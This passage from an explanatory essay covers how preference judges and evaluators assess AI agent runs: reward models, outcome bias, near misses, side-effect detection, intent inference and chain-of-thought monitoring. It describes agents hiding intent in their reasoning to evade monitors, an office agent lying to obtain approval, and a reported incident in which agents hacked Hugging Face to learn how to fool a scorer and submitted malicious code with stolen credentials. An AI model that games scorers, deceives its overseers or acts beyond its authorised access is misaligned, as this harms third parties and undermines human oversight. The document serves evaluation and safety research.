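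*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences. Its reward model scores each step given everything before it, and weights each step based on the whole segment. It then adds up the weighted scores and puts the total into the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows the average scores over eight runs (higher is better) of agents trained with different reward models, which were all trained on the same human verdicts.

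| Tasks | True task reward | No memory | Memory design from Early and colleagues | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

With human labels, memory alone helped a little in the mazes but did slightly worse than no memory with the robot arm. The Preference Transformer did much better in the mazes, but it differs from the other models in its network design and how it weights steps, so the gain may not come from its handling of order.

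### Success rates and speed

Benchmarks for AI agents often score each run only by whether the agent succeeded. Diaz measured how often this makes two systems look the same. In five families of benchmarks, covering software engineering, office work, text adventures and other tasks, two systems tied on 74.9% of comparisons. Counting partial progress at the end of the run reduced ties to 49.7%. Three measures that also depend on when the agent made its progress reduced them to between 34% and 35%.

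Lexicographic return, the simplest of the three, assigns each level of progress the first step at which a run reaches it, or infinity if the run never does. The preferred run is the one with the smaller value at the highest level where the two runs differ. A successful run therefore beats an unsuccessful one, and if both succeed, the faster one wins. If they succeed at the same step, or both fail, the comparison moves to lower levels of progress.

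Some benchmarks record only success and the number of steps. Adding the step count cut ties from about 75% to 37% in the four benchmarks where Diaz had no other information. A single extra number can therefore distinguish many runs that success alone leaves tied.

The step count has to stay attached to each run, as an example from Diaz's paper shows. Two systems attempt five tasks:

| Task | Steps taken by A | Steps taken by B | Faster system |
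|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 5 | 1 | Failed | A |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | |
| Average steps when successful | 7.2 | 7.75 | |

System B was faster than system A on each of the four tasks that both completed, averaging 7.75 steps to A's 8.75. A looks faster on the overall average because B's average leaves out task 5, which B failed, while A's includes the single step A needed for it. A also looks more reliable on average, and someone who needs every task done may reasonably choose it.

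Diaz also tested the measures on agents whose true ranking was known, making 19 worse versions of a perfect agent in each of three simple games by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. Lexicographic return put 95.6% of the pairs in the right order. The success rate managed only 12.8%, because nearly all the agents eventually succeeded. The test favours measures of speed, since random moves mostly waste time. But when both sets of runs came from the same model, none of the measures found a significant difference, so the extra distinctions were not just noise.

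All three measures assume that sooner is better. If success means an empty folder, run B succeeds at step 41 and run A at step 42, so lexicographic return ranks B higher because A spent a step on the backup. The measures also penalise any agent that stops to check its work or ask permission, unless the definition of success includes those steps. Diaz acknowledges that a preference for speed may be undesirable in some domains, and that the measures are less valid when the recorded progress doesn't match what people value.

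### People compress sequences too

A person who watches an entire run still has to turn it into one verdict. People seem to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end (the peak–end rule), rather than by adding up all its moments. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes a related effect, duration neglect, in which the length of an experience has limited influence on how people later rate it.

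*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments, in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one. Adding up the discomfort at each moment cannot explain this choice, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

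*From Experience to Memory* describes a similar pattern in a 1993 study of short films. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt during each film, then rated the whole film afterwards. The most extreme slider rating and the final one, together with a weighted average of the two, best predicted the overall rating.

Other studies found limits to the peak-end rule. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that after a demanding mental task, the peak, the end and the average each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not. For ordinary days, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study across three national samples in which the time-weighted average feeling was the best predictor and people largely ignored how the day ended. The same paper describes evidence that the influence of peaks and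 endings fades after several weeks.

These studies asked people to rate their own experiences, which is different from judging an agent's work. A reviewer with a log can reread it, and a checklist can direct attention to the middle of a run. Still, if reviewers give extra weight to the ending, run B has an advantage even when they have the full record, because it ends with a completed backup. *Alignment in Time* (2026) treats this tendency as a design principle for AI systems that work over long periods. Its method concentrates a limited computing budget on recovering from the worst moments and finishing well, rather than on keeping every step equally good.

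A reward model with memory could learn a reviewer's bias towards endings just as it learns a rule about backups. Early and colleagues argue that the model should include such biases so that it describes the reviewer accurately. They leave open whether an agent should then aim for the rating the reviewer would give or the one the reviewer would give without the bias.

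## Near misses and side effects

In run C, the office agent tries to delete current files, and only a locked folder stops it. A tally of losses would leave out this attempt because no files were lost.

### What makes a run a near miss

Whether a run is a near miss depends on the states it passed through as well as how it ended. Let h(s) be the chance that a serious harm follows from state s, taking into account the agent's usual behaviour and any other uncertainty. A run is a near miss if h(s) rose above some limit at any step and the harm did not happen. The limit is a choice, and an owner might reasonably set it at 5% for an irreversible loss.

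Suppose that one in five of the drive's current folders is locked at any moment because a colleague is working in it. The chance of losing the files would have been 80% when the agent in run C sent its command. It fell to zero a moment later, and the final state doesn't show that the files were ever at risk.

Other events can leave the same tally:

| What the agent does | Was a serious harm likely? | Did a harm happen? | What the tally shows |
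|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to delete current files, but a lock stops it (run C) | Yes | No | 0 current files lost |
| Types the name of a folder that does not exist and gets an error | No | No | 0 current files lost |
| Deletes current files, then restores them from the backup | Yes | Yes, for a while | 0 current files lost, if the count comes at the end |
| Removes colleagues' access to the drive while clearing old files | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because no column covers access |

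The mistyped name was a mistake that posed no danger. The restored files were missing for a time, and a colleague may have needed them then. The change to access is a side effect, an unintended change outside the task. A new column would record it, if somebody thought to add one beforehand. Recording a near miss takes more than a new column, because someone has to estimate what could have happened.

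### Fifty runs without a loss

If a policy causes a serious loss in 2% of its runs, a tally of 50 runs has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of showing no losses. Fifty runs without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate of up to 5.8%.

Suppose that another 20% of the policy's runs contain a near miss. About ten of the 50 runs would show one, and the chance that none would is 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 70,000. A tally of losses omits these near misses, even though a reviewer would need only 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 149 for a loss.

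In this example, 22% of runs reach a dangerous state, and one in eleven of those ends in a loss:

loss rate = share of runs that reach danger × chance that danger ends in a loss = 22% × 1/11 = 2%

Near misses help a reviewer quickly estimate how often dangerous moments occur. To estimate how likely those moments are to end in a loss, the reviewer needs simulation, knowledge of the system or records of actual losses. Counting only near misses can mislead, because a policy whose dangerous moments always ended in a loss would have no near misses.

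### Luck or a working safeguard

If the owner locks every current folder on purpose, the lock in run C worked as intended. If the lock is perfectly reliable, there was never any chance of harm, so the run was not a near miss. Even if the lock is less reliable, each blocked attempt is some evidence that the safeguard works, and someone evaluating the agent and the drive together can fairly count it in the system's favour.

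This is less convincing when the judge is comparing agents. The agent deserves no credit for the lock, and would presumably make the same slip on a drive without one. A run in which the agent noticed the wrong folder name and cancelled the command itself would deserve more credit. The judge needs to know what prevented the loss to tell these cases apart.

The harder problem is that h(s) requires a model of what could have happened. The 80% figure is based on treating the lock as a matter of chance. A reviewer who knows that this particular folder is always locked would put the danger at zero, while one who considers the same command on other companies' drives, where locks are rare, might put it near 100%. Reviewers can therefore disagree about what to hold fixed even when they agree on every line of the log. With software agents, developers can sometimes restore the state just before the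 command and rerun the agent many times, but they still have to decide whether the locks should vary between runs.

### The regret model

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to express how promising a situation is. The optimal value of a state, written V*(s), is the return that an agent could expect from that state onwards if it acted perfectly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used it to build an alternative to the usual choice formula, which looks only at the rewards collected during a segment. Their model uses the segment's regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of perfect decisions. Where actions have predictable results:

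regret = V*(start) − (rewards during the segment + V*(end))

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(regret(B) − regret(A))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out close to crashing and escapes with a scrape. With some illustrative numbers, the comparison looks like this:

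| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | 10 | 9 |
| Rewards during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V* at the end | −90 | 10 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The usual formula favours the car that is about to crash with a probability of 73%, because the scrape loses a point and the crash happens after the clip ends. The regret model favours the escape almost every time.

The formula above works for clips that end in danger, but it fails for a complete run that passes through danger and comes out safely. It contains only the first and last values, because those in between cancel out. When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues use a longer version:

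regret = sum over all steps of V*(state) − Q*(state, action)

Q* is the return the agent could expect if it took this action and then acted perfectly. If losing the current files lowers the return by 100 and the folder is unlocked 80% of the time, the command in run C adds 80 to the regret, whether or not the folder turns out to be locked. The longer version penalises run C for the risk it took, even though its result was as good as run A's.

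When a judge is perfectly consistent, judging by results alone loses information about risk that no amount of data restores. In an example from the paper, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A judge who always picks the run with the higher reward ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so these rankings can't show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who follows regret ranks the gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9, whether the agent wins or loses. If a judge who goes by results makes random errors of the kind the usual formula assumes, the frequency of the errors reveals how large the differences in reward are.

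### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. In a simple grid world, a delivery van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned the rules through practice games, which presented the points as dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

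Participants' choices depended on how good the start and end states were, as well as on the points collected. Among pairs with the same difference in points, they tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more. The regret model also predicted choices better, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual formula and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond roughly to giving the actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the improvement is modest and much of people's behaviour remained unexplained.

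Both models produced nearly optimal driving with large samples of the human preferences, but the regret model did so more often with smaller samples. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the usual formula, which produced worse than random driving without them.

The participants had learned exactly what everything was worth, and the van always moved as instructed, so the study shows that people care where a segment leads. It did not test whether they would mark down a run like C, in which a risky action happened to turn out well.

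### When the judge is wrong about the danger

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often hold false beliefs about the environment, and that a reward model can mistake those beliefs for goals. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a segment in which the robot heads left. A learner that has the true layout, and assumes the person knows it too, will infer that something on the left is valuable.

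They propose using the bootstrapped return instead:

score = rewards during the segment + V(end)

Here V is the judge's own estimate of what comes next, which may be wrong. The learner fits the rewards and the estimates separately, so it can attribute the preference for heading left to a mistaken estimate. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions about how preferences over segments relate to preferences over whole futures, the rewards recovered this way express the judge's true goals even if the judge's beliefs are false.

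Suppose a clip ends just as the office agent sends the command to delete current files, and the judge is unconcerned because they believe the folder is always locked. If the folder isn't locked, a learner that assumes the judge's beliefs are correct may conclude that the judge doesn't mind losing the files. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the judge's calm to a wrong estimate. But the formula includes an estimate only at the end of the segment, so in a complete run that ends safely, an earlier moment of danger lowers the score only if the reward for that step already includes a penalty for the attempt.

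In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise the related objection that the judge may not know what perfect behaviour looks like. Their model adds the rewards in a segment to a rough estimate of how the agent being watched will perform afterwards. This seems closer to what people mean by danger. A car speeding towards a distant wall still has a high V*, because a perfect driver would brake in time, but a passenger who has watched this driver miss two red lights has good reason to worry.

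### Judging a decision by its result

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its result, and that training or interface design can influence which one they judge. Psychology experiments suggest that people find it hard to ignore the result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

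Across the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students gave the successful version a higher rating in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version a higher rating in 9.3%, and both the same rating in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

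Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment that is closer to a near miss. In 1981, Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses to read about poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing bad happened. The ending affected how responsible the readers thought the nurse was and how likely they thought the outcome had been. Baron and Hershey point out that this need not be a bias, since a fall may be a clue that the patient was restless, and "responsible" can mean something other than "careless".

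They argue more broadly that a result is legitimate evidence when the judge knows less than the person who made the decision. A judge who knows only that the result was bad can reasonably suspect a bad decision. A judge who reads only a tally is therefore right to use the losses it lists, although they are weak evidence. A judge with the full record of run C can see the command and may know how often folders are locked, so the lucky ending should add little. Judging by the experiments, people will probably let it count anyway. Showing reviewers the record only up to the risky step, and asking for a verdict before revealing the ending, would prevent the ending from influencing that verdict.

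### Finding side effects in web agents' runs

Benchmarks differ on what counts as a side effect. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of agents that operate a computer, annotators look for unintended changes to the computer's final state. Under that definition, neither run C nor a harm that the agent later repaired would count. Its annotators also mark bad actions inside successful runs, so the benchmark can still record such steps.

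*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and judged whether each agent had succeeded, whether it had got stuck repeating itself, and whether it had taken unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects". An agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one gets a side-effect label even if it also completes the task. The word "could" means that the definition includes near misses, but also that annotators have to imagine what might have happened.

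Lù and colleagues gave the same questions to a small model, GPT-4o mini, in four versions that showed it different amounts of the final web page. Only about 7% of the side effects it flagged were real (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real side effects it found (recall), was between 11% and 13%. Seeing more of the final page did not help. Adding a screenshot to a text version of the page cut recall from 71% to 32% and did not improve precision.

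Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeated the test with much newer models on 292 of the runs:

| Judge | F1, side effects | F1, needless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 29.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 30.0% | 89.6% |

Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", cheaper systems that return probabilities without writing text. They did no better on side effects, scoring from 6.5% to 35.3%, and one of them, Kev-4B, never predicted a side effect.

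Only 19 of the 292 runs had a side-effect label, so the scores are imprecise. For example, a judge that found 8 of the 19 and raised 20 false alarms would score 34%, and finding one more would raise its score to 37.5%. The differences between the four judges in the table therefore mean little. All four did clearly better than the baseline of flagging every run, which would score 12%. If side effects are about as common in the rest of the benchmark, GPT-4o mini did no better than that baseline.

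Rare faults also tend to produce lower F1 scores than common ones, so rarity may explain part of the gap between side effects and repetition. Kev-4B's results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Subramanian also measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a run with the fault than to a run without it, a measure that doesn't depend on how common the fault is. Kev-4B did so 93% of the time for repetition but only 62% for side effects; guessing would give 50% for either.

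Repetition is easier to recognise than a side effect because it shows in the list of actions. To recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what the task required and what each click did. For every step, Subramanian's judges saw the page's address, the action and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning. They also saw a trimmed text version of the final page, but no screenshots or earlier pages, so they may have lacked the evidence for some of the 19 cases.

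Judges may also rely too much on the agent's own account. When Lù and colleagues examined the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge, they found a run in which the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. An agent that does not notice a side effect won't mention it in its reasoning, so a judge that relies on that reasoning has even less evidence of the problem.

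## Intent

Runs C and D differ only in why the office agent sent the blocked command. In C the agent sent it by mistake, while in D it knew what the folder held and took a deliberate shortcut. An owner who learned this might forgive the first agent and stop using the second, but an owner who saw only a tally or a final-state record would have no reason to treat them differently.

### What intent means here

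For judging runs, an agent's intent is the goal that best explains its choices and predicts what it would do if circumstances changed. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we expect agents to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. From about six months, infants seem to expect an actor whose surroundings change to pursue the same goal by whatever route is now most efficient.

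Runs C and D lead to different predictions:

| Change in circumstances | If it was a slip (run C) | If it was a shortcut (run D) |
|---|---|---|
| A message lists the files and asks for confirmation | The agent cancels | The agent confirms |
| Clearing the whole folder no longer saves time | It slips as often as before | It stops trying |
| The folder names become harder to confuse | It slips less often | It tries as often as before |

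The agent's intent is separate from the user's intent, which is what the owner asked for. The owner wanted the same thing in both runs. The definition leaves open whether the agent has experiences. For example, assuming that a chess program is trying to win makes its moves easier to predict, whether or not the program feels anything.

### Does a judge need to know?

The argument for showing intent is that developers collect verdicts to shape an agent's future behaviour, and an accidental mistake predicts different behaviour from a deliberate shortcut. If a record makes the two look the same, the judge will give the same feedback on both, even though they are different problems.

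A single blocked attempt looks the same from a careful agent as from one that takes shortcuts, though the second can lose files far more often. Suppose the careful agent confuses two folders in 1 job out of 100, while the other targets current files in 30. If locks stop one attempt in five, the careful agent will lose files in 0.8 jobs per 100 on average, and the other in 24.

Verdicts used in training are meant to shape future behaviour, but some verdicts have other purposes. For example, an owner deciding whether to accept today's work mainly needs to know the state of the drive.

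Errors and purposes predict different behaviour, but errors are not always the milder problem. An agent that believes every folder called "Archive" holds old files will repeat its mistake whenever it meets one, and may do more damage than an agent that occasionally takes a shortcut. The two still need different remedies, because telling the first agent what the folder contains would stop it, but would not stop the agent in run D, which already knows.

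The conclusion is easier to dispute, because a judge who punishes bad results often enough may not need to know the intent. Suppose the shortcut gains 5 points for saving time and loses 100 if current files are lost. With 80% of folders unlocked, an attempt scores 5 − 80 = −75 points on average. Training on results would therefore discourage the shortcut whatever the reason for it, including carelessness, which the owner also wants to discourage.

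This reply works well when harm is frequent, the judge notices it, and training resembles real use. But if the judge notices only one loss in 20, the average penalty falls from 80 points to 4, and the shortcut still gains a net point on average. For rare and severe harms, developers can't wait for enough bad results to train on. An agent that learns to leave current files alone because deleting them is penalised may also still skip a slow safety check on another job. A judge who knew that the agent valued speed over the owner's files could see that the deletion and the skipped check are connected.

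### How people weigh intention and result

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) measured how much intentions and results count when people judge others. Volunteers read short stories that independently varied three things: whether a person believed an action would cause harm, whether they wanted the harm, and whether the harm occurred. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, she may or may not want it to, and the partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

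Separate groups of 160 people answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

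The wording of the question to a preference judge may therefore matter. Asking which agent behaved worse should draw attention to what each agent knew, while asking which deserves the larger penalty should give more weight to what happened. Belief had by far the largest influence on three of the four ratings, and it also separates C from D. Neither agent wants to destroy files for its own sake, but the agent in D knows that its command would destroy them.

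Beliefs and desires counted as much when nobody came to harm as when somebody did, which suggests that people would distinguish between two near misses if they knew the reasons. In a further experiment, Cushman found that people blamed would-be harmers less when something else harmed the victim than when no harm occurred. For example, Jenny's partner let go in time but then picked up a different piece of hot metal and got burned. By the same logic, reviewers might blame the agent in run D less if a colleague later deleted the same files by accident.

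The stories stated what Jenny believed and wanted, but a judge has to infer what an AI agent believed and wanted. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes "backwards inference", in which an outcome influences what people think the person had in mind. A judge who sees only a bad result may therefore assume a bad intention.

### Patterns across choices

One way to infer intent is to look at what an agent chose and what else it could have done. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

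P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with this goal would act this way in this environment. The second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The researchers assumed that agents usually take the most efficient route to their goal but sometimes deviate from it. They showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked about the figures' goals, during the movement or afterwards. The answers were consistent with people reasoning in roughly this way, at least in simple mazes.

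The same calculation works for the office agent. Suppose one agent in ten takes shortcuts, and the two kinds of agent target current files at the rates given earlier, 30% and 1%. After one attempt, the chance that the agent takes shortcuts is:

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

After a second attempt on another job, the chance that the agent takes shortcuts rises to 99%. If only one agent in 1,000 takes shortcuts, however, the chance after a single attempt is just 3%. The inference depends heavily on what the judge believed beforehand, because different goals can produce the same action. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a chef who sends a cook to fetch two eggs could be planning a frittata or a soufflé.

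The models Baker and colleagues tested also assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. They cannot represent false beliefs, so a mistaken command looks like either a random deviation or evidence of a different goal. Marklund and Van Roy raised a similar objection to the regret model. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller version in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to see. To apply that version to run C, a judge would need to know what the agent observed as well as what it did, including whether it had seen the folder's contents before sending the command.

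Outcome tallies and final-state records lose this evidence because they leave out the options the agent passed up. A short clip keeps some choices but rarely enough to show a pattern. Even two full trajectories may not be enough, since C and D can contain the same commands in the same order. The agent's other jobs might reveal its intent, and a summary could report how often the agent targeted current files when doing so would save time and how often it targeted them when doing so would not.

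### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In run D, the agent might write that clearing the whole folder would be quicker. That line would not appear in a tally, a final state, a log of actions or a written account limited to observable actions.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) tested how much this evidence helps monitors, which are models that check another model's work for misbehaviour. Monitors that read the reasoning far outperformed those that saw only actions and outputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also used reasoning to catch models cheating on its tests, according to its *June–August 2025 progress report*. The models knew that users did not want this, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

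In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only the final answer still did much worse than those that read the reasoning. The paper studies models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing each word. In several examples from a small model, more passes led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned a cue in the prompt, though the reasoning still made the connection to the cue explicit.

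*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of monitoring with and without access to reasoning. The companies use different tasks and measures, so the size of the benefit from that access is hard to compare between them.

Reasoning also helps with prediction, which is part of the definition of intent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, and using chains of thought instead led to the same conclusion. About two thirds of the errors remained, so a judge should treat an agent's reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence.

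### When the reasoning misleads

Written reasoning may not be the real cause of an action. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words do not reflect that computation.
- The model hides its real reasoning in word choices or patterns that a reader would not notice.

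Each problem needs its own test. To detect after-the-fact justifications, researchers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. For the second problem, they can alter the reasoning and see whether performance changes as expected. For the third, they can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording contained hidden information.

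*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one explanation from one run is weak evidence. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning only if, for a given prompt, the reasoning carries information about what the model goes on to do. Even then, a real monitor may fail to use that information.

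The problem may be growing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what its reasoning contains. A model would probably need such control to mislead deliberately, though Davies and Bearman point out that having it does not mean a model uses it that way.

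Training can also make an agent's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intent. If developers penalise certain content in the reasoning, a model may learn to hide its bad intentions and keep acting on them. A preference judge who reads the reasoning can accidentally encourage this by favouring runs in which the agent sounds well-meaning. The agent in run D might then learn to write that the folder seems to contain old files before sending the same command, which would make its action look like a mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by showing the reasoning to monitors but not to judges whose verdicts train the agent. However, those judges then lose what may be the only evidence in a single run that distinguishes run C from run D.

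### Behaviour in varied situations

The most direct way to find out what an agent would do in other circumstances is to put it in them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used goals inferred from an agent's behaviour to predict its actions in new situations. Conversely, a developer can use the agent's behaviour in new situations to test a guess about its goal.

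*Propensity Inference* (2026) varies features of a model's setting to find out which ones affect its behaviour. One is an instruction about unwanted actions, whose five versions range from encouraging the model to ignore common expectations to a detailed ban on deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Another feature ranges from strongly encouraging the model to act independently to requiring it to consult humans.

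For the office agent, the most useful change would be to remove the time saving. If the agent's attempts on current files then stop, it was probably making them to save time. The effect of a warning against unwanted actions would be harder to interpret, because the warning might make a careless agent check its typing as well as deter a deliberate one.

Each version needs repeated runs. At the rates used earlier, an agent that takes shortcuts would almost certainly target current files at least once in 20 runs, while a careful agent would have an 18% chance of doing so. These tests need a safe copy of the drive, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

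Even a full record of a single run lacks this evidence. Averaging across versions of the task can also remove it. If a summary gives one failure rate for all versions, the judge can't see that the attempts stopped when the time saving disappeared.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An obvious explanation was that they wanted the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the break-in as an attempt to steal them. It also reported METR's call for investigators of such incidents to ask which "motives" drove the behaviour and how they arose.

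METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) pointed to a different main motive. The agents had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program. Many of the tasks were impossible, but the agents had already found a way to work out the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in another way. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

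METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. For 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an AI model listed every motive it could find. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Some agents may have wanted the transcripts for clues about the scorer.

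The distinction affects the remedy because better protection for the answers would deter an agent that wants to copy them, but an agent that wants to fool the scorer could look for another way. The reasoning also showed that the attack was not a misunderstanding, since agents often recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI agent that METR had review the incident suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission.

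## Right results reached by wrong procedures

In run E, the office agent gets the owner's approval by falsely saying it has checked the backup. If the backup happens to be complete, the owner still gets the right result: the old files are gone, a copy exists and no current files are missing.

### What counts as procedure

Procedure covers the steps an agent must take, the means it may use, and whether its statements along the way are true. Some rules specify an order, such as making the backup before the deletion, but an agent can follow the right order and still break another rule, as in run E.

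Following procedure also differs from using little effort, and a step count would be a poor way to find violations. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, that ask an agent to help a patient obtain care, such as a new walker. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. Part of the gap arises because harder cases take longer and offer more chances to break a rule. But even when the same model tried the same case several times, the rule-breaking run was shorter in only 33% of 75 pairs.

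### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) propose Procedure-Aware Evaluation. The method centres on four checks for contradictions between the rules, the information the agent saw, what it said and what it did.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a $200 flight from 5 March to 7 March. The airline charges $50 for the change. The agent could make the right booking and still fail any of the checks:

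| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the agent saw and what it said | It tells the customer that the original fare was $150 |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | It says that the airline charges $80 for changes |
| Policy compliance | The rules and what the agent did | It changes the booking before the customer agrees |
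| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | It reports that there was no fee after charging $50 |

Run E fails the last check. A judge can notice this only by comparing the claim in the agent's message to the owner with the log of the agent's actions.

Cao and colleagues add two checks: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question. A successful run must pass all six checks to still count as a success. They applied the method to τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A GPT-5 judge read the rules, the expected result and the full transcript of each run.

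| Model | Shop: all successes | Shop: successes without a violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: successes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

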